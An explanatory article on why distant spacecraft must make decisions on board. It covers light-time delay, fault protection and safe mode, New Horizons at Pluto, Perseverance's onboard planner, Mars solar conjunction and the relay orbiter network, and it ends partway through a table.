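# Space missions whose distance from Earth forces decisions on board

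## Why can a distant spacecraft not be steered from Earth?

Controllers on Earth read the measurements a spacecraft sends back by radio, decide what it should do next and transmit commands. Near Earth, this exchange takes a second or two and can come close to remote control. On missions to other planets, the spacecraft often has to act before an answer from Earth could arrive, so its designers must give it some onboard authority, meaning decisions that the spacecraft or its crew may make and carry out without approval from Earth. Landers on Mars already work this way. Dragonfly, NASA's rotorcraft for Saturn's moon Titan, will have to, and so would a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa or a crew at Mars.

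Distance is the best-known reason, though on many missions it accounts for only a small part of the wait.

### Light time

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The time a signal takes between Earth and a spacecraft is the one-way light time, and a question and its answer take twice as long. Within the solar system astronomers measure distance in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the distance from the Sun to Earth's orbit, which NASA puts at about 150 million km. Light crosses it in 499 seconds, according to The Astrophysics Spectator, so the conversion is a single multiplication:

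one-way light time in seconds = 499 × distance in AU

Jupiter, for example, orbits the Sun at 5.2 AU and Earth at 1 AU, so the two planets are about 4.2 AU apart when they are on the same side of the Sun and 6.2 AU apart when they are on opposite sides. A radio signal takes about 35 minutes to travel the shorter distance and 52 minutes to travel the longer one. The true range is slightly wider because neither orbit is a perfect circle. The table converts the smallest and largest distances in reference sheets such as the *Mars Fact Sheet* and the *Saturn Fact Sheet* into signal travel times.

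| Body | Distance from Earth (million km) | One-way light time | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 0.363–0.406 | 1.2–1.4 s | 2.4–2.7 s |
| Venus | 38.2–261.0 | 2.1–14.5 min | 4.2–29.0 min |
| Mars | 55.7–401.3 | 3.1–22.3 min | 6.2–44.6 min |
| Jupiter | 588.5–968.1 | 32.7–53.8 min | 65–108 min |
| Saturn | 1,195.5–1,658.5 | 66.5–92.2 min | 133–184 min |

A signal from Earth takes the same time to reach Europa as Jupiter, and Titan as Saturn, to within a few seconds. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, will be one light-day from Earth on November 18, 2026, according to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, and from then on a message and its reply will take two days.

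Because of this delay, controllers distinguish the time when something happens at a spacecraft from the time when they hear about it. On the occasion described in *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*, a post from ESA's Mars Express mission, whatever controllers saw on their screens had happened at Mars more than 13 minutes earlier.

### The decision loop

Suppose that something happens on a spacecraft and that people on Earth are to decide what to do about it. The time from the event to the arrival of their answer is the decision loop, and it has five parts:

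decision loop = wait for a contact window + signal to Earth + human analysis and approval + wait for an uplink window + signal back

A contact window is a period when the spacecraft can exchange signals with Earth, either directly or through a relay (another spacecraft that passes the signals on). An uplink window is a period when Earth can send commands. Each signal term includes both the light time and the time the radio needs to transmit the whole message. When people see the result of each command before sending the next, engineers say the ground is in the loop.

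The other quantity that matters is the time to effect, the time between an event and the harm or lost opportunity it causes if nobody acts. Earth can decide only if the decision loop is shorter than the time to effect. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) makes essentially the same comparison, between the timescale of commanding from Earth and the timescale on which the vehicle and its surroundings change. It adds that where engineers can predict what will happen, they can write the response beforehand, and the mission survives a loop that is far too slow. Decisions on board are needed when the loop is too slow and the environment is also unpredictable.

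The test is stricter for failures. *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, counts the time needed to detect a failure, diagnose it, choose a response and carry it out. These steps must all finish before the failure prevents the goal from being met. A command to cool an overheating battery is useless if it arrives one minute before the battery reaches its temperature limit and cooling takes ten minutes. Deciding on board doesn't guarantee success either. In its rules for spacecraft that carry people, NASA accepts that some catastrophic faults cannot be detected or isolated in time.

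Two cases show how differently the sum can come out. The light times in them are real and the other numbers are only illustrative.

An orbiter at Mars has a battery that is 6 °C below its temperature limit and warming by 0.5 °C a day, so the time to effect is 12 days. The orbiter waits 8 hours for a contact, and its signal takes 22 minutes to reach Earth because Mars is at its farthest. Engineers spend 24 hours finding the cause and approving a change of heater settings, then wait another 8 hours for an uplink window. The command takes 22 minutes to arrive. The decision loop takes a little under 41 hours in total, which leaves more than ten days to spare. Signal travel accounts for less than 2 percent of the loop. If the battery were warming by 12 °C a day, the time to effect would be 12 hours, and the loop would be too long even if radio signals were instantaneous.

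Suppose a vehicle is descending towards the surface of Mars at 20 meters per second, and at a height of 600 meters its camera shows boulders where it is about to land. The time to effect is 30 seconds. Even with Mars at its closest, continuous contact and controllers who answer instantly, the picture takes 3.1 minutes to reach Earth. By then the vehicle will have landed or crashed more than two and a half minutes earlier. For even an instant answer to arrive in time, the camera would have had to show the boulders from a height of more than 7.4 km. On the Moon, the same descent would leave a person about 27 seconds to look at the picture and react, which is tight but not ruled out by the speed of light.

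### Four causes of delay

The word "delay" often covers four separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Light time, the time a signal takes to travel between Earth and the spacecraft, is the only delay that engineers cannot shorten. Planners can have the vehicle stop in a stable state and wait for instructions before each important decision, as a rover does at the end of a drive. If it cannot stop in a stable state, they must either prepare the response in advance or let the vehicle choose it.

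Interrupted contact lengthens the two waiting terms. A lander loses sight of Earth as the body it stands on rotates, the Sun can block the signal for days or weeks during solar conjunction, and the large antennas on Earth also serve other spacecraft. The extreme example in Amini and colleagues is a proposed Mercury lander that would work through the night there without ground contact for six weeks, although a signal takes only minutes to travel between Mercury and Earth. Relay satellites and more antenna time can shorten these waits.

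A low data rate makes communication with Earth take longer. At 2 kilobits per second, a 50-megabit set of images takes almost seven hours to send, several times the longest light time from Saturn. Amini and colleagues describe this difficulty for rotorcraft such as Dragonfly and Ingenuity, the small helicopter that flew on Mars, because people on Earth need large maps of the terrain to plan a flight and the link carries little data. A bigger antenna or a relay helps, as does sending less data. For example, onboard software on Earth Observing-1, a satellite in Earth orbit, discarded images that clouds had spoiled.

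A short vehicle lifetime limits how many times the mission can go through the decision loop, even though each loop takes just as long. A lander that lasts ten days with a decision loop of 20 hours can get twelve answers from Earth. Its designers can try to prolong its life or make each answer cover more work. For landers on Venus or Europa, Amini and colleagues suggest that onboard software use quick laser measurements, which need few resources, to pick the spot before the vehicle commits to slow, resource-intensive drilling. A tight schedule has the same effect as a short life. Intrepid, a proposed lunar rover, would have to cover 1,800 km in four years. To keep that pace, people could intervene at most once every 6 to 16 km, or about 110 to 300 times in the whole mission, even though a signal takes only 1.3 seconds to travel between Earth and the Moon.

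A lander on Europa would have all four problems. A relay orbiter would shorten the gaps in contact and raise the data rate, but it would not change the signal's travel time or the battery's capacity.

### Fault protection and safe mode

The oldest and most common decisions made on board are responses to failures. A system called fault protection, which is mostly software with some hardware, detects a failure and responds with a prepared action. For instance, when the supply voltage stays below a set value for a set time, the power system cuts power to all nonessential equipment and signals the command computer, which starts a recovery routine.

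NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a design practice from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), limits such onboard responses to failures that controllers could not feasibly or practically handle themselves, or that need action within two weeks. This rule applies the loop test with a generous margin. The battery with 12 days left would qualify, even though Earth's answer took only 41 hours in the example. The margin makes sense because contact is not always so frequent. JPL's rules in NASA's *Initialization*, part of the agency's software handbook, derive a typical figure of 14 days from the interval between contacts. With contacts that far apart, the battery could reach its limit before anybody on Earth knew of the problem.

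If a fault is serious, or if the software cannot resolve it, the spacecraft usually enters safe mode. It stops its planned work, switches off its instruments and other inessential equipment, and turns so that it stays powered, keeps a stable temperature and can receive commands from Earth. Where these aims conflict, the 1995 practice puts protecting the hardware first, receiving commands second and transmitting third. The spacecraft must be able to stay in safe mode for about two weeks. It doesn't resume the interrupted work until people have found the cause and decided to go on. SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reported that Juno, NASA's Jupiter orbiter, entered safe mode during its 71st close approach to the planet and later returned to normal operations.

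Safe mode can itself go wrong. NASA's Lewis satellite was lost because its safe mode had a design flaw and its operators trusted the untested mode and didn't watch the spacecraft closely enough. False alarms are another problem. Johnson and colleagues explain that a threshold close to normal readings catches more real failures but also triggers more responses to failures that never happened.

A spacecraft in cruise can acceptably stop and wait because it coasts on a path that gravity determines, gets its power from sunlight or a nuclear source, and has nothing nearby to hit. It loses little but time. This holds only if the spacecraft is really coasting. Dawn, which travelled to the dwarf planet Ceres under continuous gentle thrust from an electric engine, lost four days of thrust on its approach and reached its first planned orbit 26 days late. According to Amini and colleagues, a seven-day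 loss could have delayed it by about 50 days.

Safe mode is unsuitable when waiting for instructions from Earth would endanger a spacecraft or shorten its mission. A rotorcraft in flight needs constant corrections from its motors and computer, so it would fall if it switched them off to wait. A descending vehicle keeps descending whatever its software does. A lander with a draining battery uses up charge it needs for work while it waits. If it has enough charge for 20 days of work and safe mode halves its consumption, the customary two-week wait would use 35 percent of that charge.

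Engineers therefore reverse the priorities during what they call critical events. When a spacecraft fires its engine to enter orbit around a planet, an interrupted burn can send it past the planet for good, so the 1995 practice ranks completing the event above the safety of the spacecraft until the event is over. Designers may disable some fault monitors so that a false alarm cannot stop the burn. If a computer fails, the spacecraft switches to a duplicate if it has one. Otherwise, it may restart its only computer during the event, if there is time. Amini and colleagues want to extend this kind of recovery beyond a few rehearsed events. On a close pass of Europa, where radiation can reset components, a spacecraft that stopped to wait for Earth might miss the measurements it was sent to make. They therefore propose software that restores enough function to continue measuring.

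### How much an onboard decision leaves open

All these are onboard decisions in some sense, but they differ in how much people settled beforehand.

In automatic execution, people decide in advance both the trigger and the response. Command sequences, which are lists of commands that run at set times or after set events, are examples, as is most fault protection. If a spacecraft turns too slowly and its software switches to the spare thrusters, an engineer chose that response years earlier.

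When software has choice within limits, people set the goal and the boundaries, and the software selects the means based on what it measures. NASA's Deep Impact mission had to hit a comet 7 km across at 10 km per second, and nobody could determine the comet's exact size, shape and orbit from the ground in advance. People chose the comet, and the navigation software steered the impactor using measurements made on the way in. On the Mars rover Curiosity, software called AEGIS picks rocks for the laser instrument according to the scientists' preferences. Amini and colleagues report that it found the preferred kind of outcrop 93 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for aiming blind. In a trial on Earth, a rover that received the purpose of a whole campaign instead of detailed commands planned its own activities and needed 80 percent fewer Martian days for the campaign.

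To choose its own goals, a spacecraft or crew would have to decide what is worth doing. This can be hard to distinguish from choosing within limits that people have set. Suppose an orbiter mapping Jupiter's moon Io detects a volcanic plume and reschedules its observations to follow it. If scientists had listed plumes as worth following, the software chose within limits. If it put an unlisted phenomenon ahead of the mapping it was sent to do, it chose a goal. NASA's definition of autonomy, quoted by Amini and colleagues, is "the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control", which does not specify where the goals come from. Short times to effect seldom require a choice of goals. The vehicle above the boulders has 30 seconds to find a clear spot, but people decided long before launch that it should land, and roughly where.

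## How far can commands written in advance take a mission?

People decide in advance most of what a distant spacecraft does without contacting Earth, and they write these decisions into command sequences. This method worked for a flight past Pluto, but it works less well for a rover whose drives and heating never take quite as long as expected.

### From a request to a running command

*Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) describes how a Mars rover team prepares a day's commands. Scientists and engineers start with plain requests, such as a picture of a certain rock from a certain angle. They lay these out on a timeline and simulate the result. Because the rover cannot do everything they want, the team must agree which activities matter most. Once the team has a plan that is safe for the rover, engineers translate each activity into commands and transmit them. A plan often covers one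 sol, a Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes.

On Curiosity, a master sequence of commands starts several submaster sequences, and each of these starts the sequences that do the actual work, according to *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024). People on Earth set the order and timing and check that the arrangement respects the rover's limits.

The simplest commands run at set times. For example, a spacecraft might be told to turn its camera to a rock at 12:00 and take the picture at 12:05. Set times let a team plan around events whose timing is fixed, such as an orbiter passing overhead. But if the turn takes six minutes, the camera takes the picture while it is still moving.

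A command can instead wait for the previous one to end, so that the camera takes the picture only when it has finished turning to the rock. This prevents the blurred image and wastes no time after a quick turn. But nobody on Earth knows exactly when the camera will take the picture, and a turn that never finishes holds up every command after it. Engineers therefore usually add a time limit.

Other commands run only when a specified event occurs. For example, a camera may be set to film dust when the wind exceeds 15 meters per second. It may film nothing all day if the wind stays calm, or a faulty sensor may start it in still air.

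Sequences can also contain conditions, so that a rover measures one rock if its drive succeeded and another if it didn't. Such sequences quickly become hard to check, because every yes-or-no condition can double the number of ways the day might go. Ten conditions can produce 1,024 possibilities, far more than a team can simulate and approve before the next transmission.

### New Horizons at Pluto

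NASA's New Horizons flew past Pluto on July 14, 2015, at a height of about 12,500 km and a speed of about 14 km per second. It could not stop or return for a second try. Pluto was almost 32 AU from Earth, so a signal took about 4 hours and 25 minutes each way. In the time a signal took to make the round trip, the spacecraft travelled more than 400,000 km, roughly the distance from Earth to the Moon.

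The New Horizons team wrote the commands for the 2015 Pluto encounter as a single nine-day sequence and rehearsed it on the spacecraft two years before arrival. The cameras were fixed to the spacecraft's body, so the whole spacecraft had to turn to aim them and could not keep its antenna pointed at Earth at the same time. It therefore spent most of July 14 making observations while out of contact with Earth. The signal confirming that it had survived reached Earth 13 hours after the closest approach.

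Stored commands could run New Horizons' flyby of Pluto because engineers could predict nearly everything that mattered. Gravity determined the paths of the spacecraft, Pluto and its moons. After nine and a half years, New Horizons arrived about one minute earlier than engineers had predicted at launch. At flyby speed, a spacecraft that is 100 seconds early is 1,400 km from its planned position, which is more than half of Pluto's diameter, so navigators kept refining their estimate of the arrival time with pictures taken during the approach.

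The encounter sequence almost didn't start on time. On July 4, controllers lost contact with New Horizons for 81 minutes. Its main computer had been compressing old data while writing the encounter sequence into permanent memory, and the two jobs together overloaded it. Fault protection switched to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode. NASA found that the cause was a timing flaw in the commands sent to the spacecraft, and that no hardware or software was broken.

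The encounter sequence was due to start on July 7. The remaining three days allowed at most eight exchanges with the spacecraft, even if engineers had answered every message instantly. They returned it to its main computer, restored the files it needed and started the sequence on schedule. They lost some distant observations because of the interruption, but none that the mission's main objectives required.

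The team could recover because the failure came early. On July 4, New Horizons was still more than 11 million km from Pluto, so it had time to wait in safe mode. With the same wait ten days later, the mission would have missed its flyby. For the close encounter, the team had therefore set up the spacecraft to restore itself after a failure and rejoin the command sequence without waiting for Earth.

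### The cost of caution

Rover teams can't predict exactly how long each activity will take. A drive takes longer when the wheels slip, and a motor takes longer to warm up on a cold morning. Curiosity has little computing power, so it needs detailed instructions for most of its work, as *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018) explains. To write them, people must assume what state the rover will be in at every point of the day. They estimate cautiously, so the rover repeatedly leaves time and energy unused.

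Time estimates have to be cautious because each added activity increases the chance that at least one will overrun. Suppose that four activities follow one another in fixed slots, each slot is long enough nine times out of ten, and overruns are independent. All four activities then fit on only 66 percent of days (0.9⁴). To raise this to 96 percent, the team must make each slot long enough 99 times out of 100, which means allowing time for delays that rarely happen.

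In this invented example, a rover has to be ready for a relay contact at 15:00. The team allows 60 minutes for heating the wheel motors, 120 for a drive, 30 for pictures of the new site and 60 for a laser measurement of a rock. These slots fill the time from 10:00 to 14:30. The scientists also want to film the clouds, but that needs a 45-minute slot and only 30 minutes remain, so they leave it out. On the day, everything goes faster than planned.

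| Activity | Time allowed | Time taken | Fixed sequence | Rescheduled on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the motors | 60 min | 35 min | 10:00–10:35 | 10:00–10:35 |
| Drive | 120 min | 85 min | 11:00–12:25 | 10:35–12:00 |
| Photograph the site | 30 min | 20 min | 13:00–13:20 | 12:00–12:20 |
| Measure a rock | 60 min | 50 min | 13:30–14:20 | 12:20–13:10 |
| Film the clouds | 45 min | 30 min | left out | 13:10–13:40 |

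With the fixed sequence, the rover works for 190 minutes and idles for 80. If it draws 60 watts while awake and idle, the idling uses 80 watt-hours. Rescheduling lets it film the clouds and still finish 80 minutes before the contact.

If the wheels slip and the drive needs 140 minutes, the fixed sequence has to stop the rover at 13:00, short of its target. The pictures then show the wrong place, and the rock may be out of the laser's reach. A rover that started driving as soon as its motors were warm, at 10:35, would arrive at 12:55 and could complete the other work, because the time saved on heating would make up for the slow drive.

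Cautious planning can also remove activities before the day begins. The plan for sol 1170 of Curiosity's mission did not meet the required battery levels, so the team had to drop the disposal of a rock sample and shorten some weather measurements (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). Energy still limits the rover's work. A plan of October 30, 2026 scheduled little activity on three sols so that the battery could recharge before more drilling (Free, 2026, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 5056-5062*). The same plan tested whether Curiosity could safely transfer data from an instrument while transmitting to an orbiter. Doing two things at once shortens the time the rover is awake, but people have to vet each pair of activities beforehand.

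Idle minutes are only part of the time rovers lose. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024) cites an analysis of three Curiosity campaigns in which 48 percent of sols contributed little to the mission's objectives. The paper attributes this to the rovers' limited autonomy, which makes them depend heavily on people on Earth. Better timing within a day doesn't help a rover that has finished its work and can't go on until people look at the results.

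### How Perseverance reschedules its day

Starting each activity as soon as the last one ends would close the gaps in the table, but the spacecraft would still need to check whether the battery has enough charge to film the clouds and whether a slow drive will overlap with the relay contact. An onboard planner makes these checks. This software chooses and reschedules activities on the spacecraft, within goals and limits that people set on Earth.

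NASA's Perseverance rover landed in February 2021 and at first carried out its activities at times its ground team had fixed in advance. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that the rover's On Board Planner took over the schedule on October 5, 2023. The planner searches through possible start times.

People send the rover a file of activities. For each activity, they give the expected duration and energy use, the range of times when it may start, and the other activities it depends on. They also mark each activity as mandatory or optional and set the lowest battery charge the rover may reach.

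The rover's planning software schedules activities one at a time. For each one, it rules out permitted start times that would draw too much power, drain the battery too far or break a dependency. It then picks a good time from the rest and moves on without revisiting its choice. This can make the schedule worse than necessary. For example, the software may put a flexible activity at noon and then leave out one that can run only at noon, although both would have fitted. Gaines explains that this approach greatly reduces the computation. The rover's processor runs at 133 MHz and shares its time among about 90 tasks. In the first year, building a schedule took six seconds on average.

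A second program carries out the schedule and checks it about once a second. If the rover is idle and a later activity is allowed to start, the program starts it early. If an activity cannot start on time, the program delays it, then cancels it if the delay gets too long. The planner builds a new schedule after bigger surprises, such as an activity that fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. It also does so after the rover wakes up and at regular intervals. Perseverance revises its schedule 16 times a day on average, according to the conference talk *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026).

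Temperature complicates this work more than anything else. Motors and instruments must be warm enough to run, and warming them takes longer in the cold morning than at midday. The planner schedules the heating along with the activity and adjusts it to the temperatures the rover measures. Two activities that need the same part warm can share the heating.

The planner also decides when the rover sleeps. Whenever Perseverance's computer is awake, even if nothing else is running, the rover uses power faster than its nuclear source supplies it (Chien 2025, in an earlier presentation of *Trusted AI on Mars*). If an activity ends early, the planner can use the spare time for an optional activity or put the rover to sleep.

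People still choose what the rover should do and which work matters most. They write the sequences that operate the arm or a camera, and the planner only starts them. It cannot change the times of communication with Earth or the orbiters. Instrument teams can also allow it no flexibility for an observation that has to happen at a certain moment. The fault monitors that guard against human errors in commands also guard against errors by the planner. The planner therefore has what the previous section calls choice within limits. The rover's self-driving software, which finds a path around rocks, is a separate program.

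JPL chose to leave some of the planner's functions switched off. One of them would have checked whether an optional activity would produce too much data, but Moffi and colleagues say its expected benefit was too small. They add that the planner was meant only to remove the largest sources of waste, not to find the best possible schedule.

### What the planner has gained

By December 2025 the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols. These totals show that it can keep working for a long time, but they are weak evidence of its benefit, because the rover would have worked on those sols anyway. Measuring the benefit requires an estimate of what the rover would have done with fixed sequences.

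*First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026), an article about a paper on Perseverance's autonomous planner, reports that the rover's science productivity has risen by more than 10 percent. Chien and colleagues write that idle time has fallen significantly.

Chien earlier reported an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which 96 percent of the optional activities succeeded, adding about 7.7 percent to the activities the team had requested outright. That figure may overstate the planner's benefit, because a team working with fixed sequences might have found room for some of the optional work. It also leaves out an effect that Chien considers more valuable: the rover ends the day with more charge, needs fewer sols for recharging and finishes its main work sooner. Before Perseverance flew, analysts had expected the planner to shorten the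 primary mission by about 70 sols, or 7 percent of the planned one and a half Martian years.

After failed attempts to collect a rock sample on sols 942 and 947, the planner switched the rover off early. Moffi and colleagues estimate that this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge, so the rover could try again on the next sol instead of recharging first. Over roughly the first year, the planner added nearly 800 meters of driving, including 75 meters on one drive.

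Some of the science also improved. The planner once started filming dust devils two hours early, which happened to be a better time to see them. Cautious heating had often left SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, warmer than ideal for its measurements. With the planner, heating can start later on a warm day, and the measurement can begin as soon as the instrument is ready.

These results come largely from the people who built the planner, but they have also published its faults. Gaines counted five anomalies in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. The rover lost an activity in two of them, though in one of those two the software was only part of the cause. None of the anomalies made the team give up the planner, although the team did return to fixed sequences for solar conjunction.

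This flexibility makes testing harder. A team can simulate a fixed sequence as one expected day, but nobody can simulate every possible day when software may reorder the work many times a day. Chien writes that the testers mainly checked the planner's abilities one by one, then converted plans that Perseverance had already run on Mars into plans for the new software. Operators also had to learn to leave the planner enough flexibility. If they gave a heated activity less than 15 minutes of leeway, their planning tool added a step that woke the rover 20 minutes earlier and used more energy than necessary.

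### When prepared commands are enough

Commands written in advance can be enough for a mission with a long decision loop if people can predict the surroundings well enough. This was true of New Horizons at Pluto, where waiting for instructions from Earth would have ruined the flyby. A command sequence can also work in unpredictable surroundings if the vehicle can safely stop when something goes wrong. Curiosity has worked this way on Mars since 2012. This leads to idle hours and lost sols, but stopping a drive short of its target seldom puts the rover in danger.

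Perseverance could also have continued with commands written in advance. It had worked for more than two and a half years without its onboard planner, which recovers time and energy that fixed sequences wasted. A lander on Europa needs a planner more, because every idle hour drains a battery it cannot recharge.

Forecasts get less accurate the longer a vehicle runs on one set of commands. If a team misjudges a rover's daily energy use by 3 percent of the battery's capacity, always in the same direction, its forecast is off by 9 percent of capacity after three sols and by 30 percent after ten. Larger margins can absorb the error, but they leave less of each day for work.

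Commands written in advance fail when the surroundings are unpredictable and the vehicle cannot wait for new ones. Controllers can tell a lander beforehand which area to land in, but not which spot there will be free of boulders.

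## How do missions work through gaps in contact, and can relay satellites close them?

About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and every spacecraft there goes two to four weeks without new commands. Shorter gaps occur every day, when a rover has no orbiter overhead or its team on Earth is asleep. Relay satellites near Mars can shorten the daily gaps, but they cannot close the long one, because their signals to Earth also pass close to the Sun.

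### Solar conjunction

Earth circles the Sun in about 365 days and Mars in 687, so Earth gains a full lap on Mars every 780 days. Halfway through each lap, the two planets are on opposite sides of the Sun. Engineers call this solar conjunction and track it with the Sun-Earth-Mars angle, the number of degrees between the Sun and Mars in Earth's sky. According to JPL's *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June Due to Sun* (2015), teams stopped sending commands while the angle was less than two degrees, almost four times the Sun's apparent width, and restricted them on the days just before and after.

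At average orbital speeds, the angle changes by a little under 0.3 degrees a day, so Mars spends about two weeks inside the limit. The actual pause varies because the orbits are not circular and teams choose different margins. For Curiosity's first conjunction, controllers planned to stop sending commands from April 4 to May 1, 2013, according to JPL's *Sun in the Way Will Affect Mars Missions in April* (2013). The latest pause was shorter, from December 29, 2025, to January 16, 2026.

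The Sun blocks the signal for only a small part of this time. Its disk is about half a degree wide, so Mars takes about two days to pass behind it, and NASA expected to lose contact completely for two days in 2023. At some conjunctions, Mars passes above or below the disk and contact is never completely lost. For the rest of the pause, the hot, ionized gas around the Sun distorts radio signals that pass through it.

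This gas affects signals in both directions, but damage to commands is more dangerous. A spacecraft can usually resend a picture that was spoiled on the way to Earth, but a command spoiled on the way to Mars might make it do something nobody intended when nobody can reliably correct it. Spacecraft check commands for errors and reject most damaged ones, but a single mistake could do far more harm than a few weeks without new commands. Roy Gladden, who managed the Mars relay network, gave the same reason in *Mars Missions Stop in Their Tracks*. A spacecraft that receives no command carries on with a plan its team has already checked.

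Controllers therefore stop sending commands but keep listening for signals. In 2013, Curiosity sent a beep directly to Earth each day, and engineers also monitored its condition through the Odyssey orbiter.

### What the rovers and orbiters did in January 2026

Before each conjunction, teams send their spacecraft what NASA calls a list of simple commands. The rovers do not drive during conjunction, and in 2015 they did not move their arms either. In its last plan before the latest pause, Curiosity's team could schedule very few activities because of constraints meant to keep the rover safe. The team said in an account carried by MarsDaily that background measurements of weather, radiation and hydrogen in the ground would continue through conjunction.

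Perseverance also kept working. Behind the Black's *Communications resume with Mars* (2026) shows a picture the rover took on January 15, the day before commanding was due to resume. The picture reached Earth several days later. Both rovers then began sending their stored data.

Orbiters have more to do, because they follow the same paths with or without commands. According to JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Lies Low With Sun Between Earth and Red Planet*, the orbiters were to relay a limited amount of data from the surface in 2021, while the spacecraft saved most of it until after conjunction. In 2023, Odyssey and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter (MRO) were to keep photographing the surface. Three weeks before the latest conjunction began, NASA lost contact with MAVEN, an orbiter that studied the Martian atmosphere, and the conjunction interrupted its attempts to restore contact.

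The Indian Panorama's *Mars is back from blackout* (2026) reported that the blackout had forced the rovers and orbiters into "autonomous mode". In this mode they did less than usual and were not given more authority. They ran commands that people had written beforehand, and the rovers avoided the activities most likely to go wrong. Perseverance's team has even set aside the rover's onboard planner for conjunction.

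An 18-day pause takes up only about 2 percent of the 780 days between conjunctions, and the rovers still collect some data during it. So software that let them drive alone for those weeks would have to be very reliable to justify the risk.

### Six weeks of night on Mercury

A lander on Mercury would lose much more if it paused whenever it lost contact. Amini and colleagues give the example of one that would land at dusk, because daytime heat would destroy it, and run on nuclear power until sunrise. Earth would be above its horizon for about three weeks, out of sight for six and visible again for the last four. A lander that did nothing during the gap would waste 46 percent of its life.

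People could still script much of the lander's work in advance, because it would stand in one place and nothing around it would change quickly. Failures are harder to handle. If a false alarm put the lander into safe mode on the first day of the gap, it would wait six weeks for help instead of the customary two. Amini and colleagues therefore consider their proposed recovery software critical for such a mission.

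Such software would give the lander more authority than a Mars rover has during conjunction, though mainly over its own recovery. A relay orbiter could remove much of the need for it by passing signals around Mercury, but the mission would have to pay for a second spacecraft.

### The relay network at Mars

Mars already has relay orbiters. Curiosity can transmit directly to Earth, but only at about 500 to 32,000 bits per second. It can send up to 2 million bits per second to an orbiter a few hundred kilometers overhead, which stores the data and forwards it to Earth with a much larger antenna. Curiosity typically sends 100 to 250 megabits during a pass of about eight minutes. Sending 250 megabits directly to Earth could take 20 hours.

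Passes are short and infrequent. An orbiter in low orbit circles Mars in about two hours, but the planet turns beneath it, so it usually rises high enough in a particular rover's sky only about twice per sol. Three of the orbiters fly in low orbits, so a rover has roughly six possible passes per sol. Its team uses those that suit the rover's power supply and plans.

NASA's Odyssey and MRO do most of the relaying for the agency's rovers, with help from the European Space Agency's Trace Gas Orbiter and Mars Express. Odyssey launched in 2001 and MRO in 2005, and all four orbiters also do scientific work (Wall, 2026, *Blue Origin wins $700 million contract to build NASA's next Mars orbiter*).

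A fifth orbiter, MAVEN, also relayed data until December 2025. It handled just over 8 percent of relay sessions during its lifetime but returned nearly 18 percent of the data from the surface, according to Kuthunur (2026), in *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*. On average, its sessions therefore carried about two and a half times as much data as those of the other orbiters. MAVEN also handled the 161 most productive sessions in the network's history.

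MAVEN passed behind Mars on December 6, 2025, with all its systems working normally, and controllers heard nothing when it should have reappeared. They sent commands blind, hoping to restart its computers. Engineers later found fragments of its signal in recordings made for a radio experiment. The fragments showed that MAVEN had entered safe mode and was spinning about 2.7 times a minute. According to Astronomy's *NASA fails to reestablish contact, decommissions MAVEN* (2026), the spin kept its solar panels from charging the batteries, which ran down within several hours. NASA ended the mission on June 3, 2026, while investigators were still looking for the root cause.

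Safe mode is supposed to give people on Earth time to help, but in MAVEN's case only a few hours passed between the fault and its harmful effects. Until investigators know what started the spin, nobody can say whether better contact or more capable onboard software would have saved the orbiter.

The rovers have kept working despite the loss. Tiffany Morgan, who directs NASA's Mars Exploration Program, told reporters that science data now arrives with "a slight delay on occasion" because fewer orbiters are in view. But the network has less spare capacity, and another failure would leave the rovers more dependent on the remaining old spacecraft.

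NASA chose Blue Origin on September 1, 2026 to build and operate the Mars Telecommunications Network, a single orbiter, under a contract worth up to about $700 million. The company must deliver the orbiter by the end of 2028, and NASA expects it to be working at Mars by 2030. Wall's *Rocket Lab protests NASA's decision* (2026) reports that Rocket Lab, a losing bidder, challenged the award on September 11 before the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts. Rocket Lab argues that the award does not appear to meet the eligibility rules set by Congress and that NASA assessed its proposal inconsistently. The office normally has 100 days to decide, in this case until about December 20.

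How much one orbiter can help the rovers depends on its orbit, which NASA did not specify in its announcement of the award. In a low orbit, it would add a couple of passes per sol. Rocket Lab had proposed an orbit that keeps pace with Mars's rotation, according to Asianet Newsable's *RKLB Stock Slips Overnight*. A satellite in such an orbit above the equator, about 17,000 km up, stays over the same spot and has about 40 percent of the planet in view. Curiosity and Perseverance are about 60 degrees of longitude apart, so one satellite could keep both in view all day.

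A rover's signal is about 1,800 times fainter at a height of 17,000 km than at 400 km, so the satellite or the rover would need a larger or more accurately pointed antenna to keep the same data rate. Mars would also come between the satellite and Earth for up to about 80 minutes per sol.

### What a continuous relay would change for a rover

Suppose a rover finishes a drive at 2 p.m. Mars time, and its team must see the new surroundings before planning the next day. Mars is 12 light-minutes away. The other times in the table are invented but plausible. With today's relays, the rover can receive its next commands 20 hours after the drive, or one sol after that if the team misses the first opportunity.

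| Part of the decision loop | Relay passes, team at work | Relay passes, team asleep | Continuous relay, full plan | Continuous relay, quick decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a relay | 2 h | 2 h | none | none |
| Store and transmit the data | 1 h | 1 h | 6 min | 6 min |
| Signal travels to Earth | 12 min | 12 min | 12 min | 12 min |
| Wait for the team | none | 12 h | none | none |
| Analysis and approval | 8 h | 8 h | 8 h | 1 h |
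| Wait to send commands | 8 h 36 min | 21 h 16 min | none | none |
| Signal travels to Mars | 12 min | 12 min | 12 min | 12 min |
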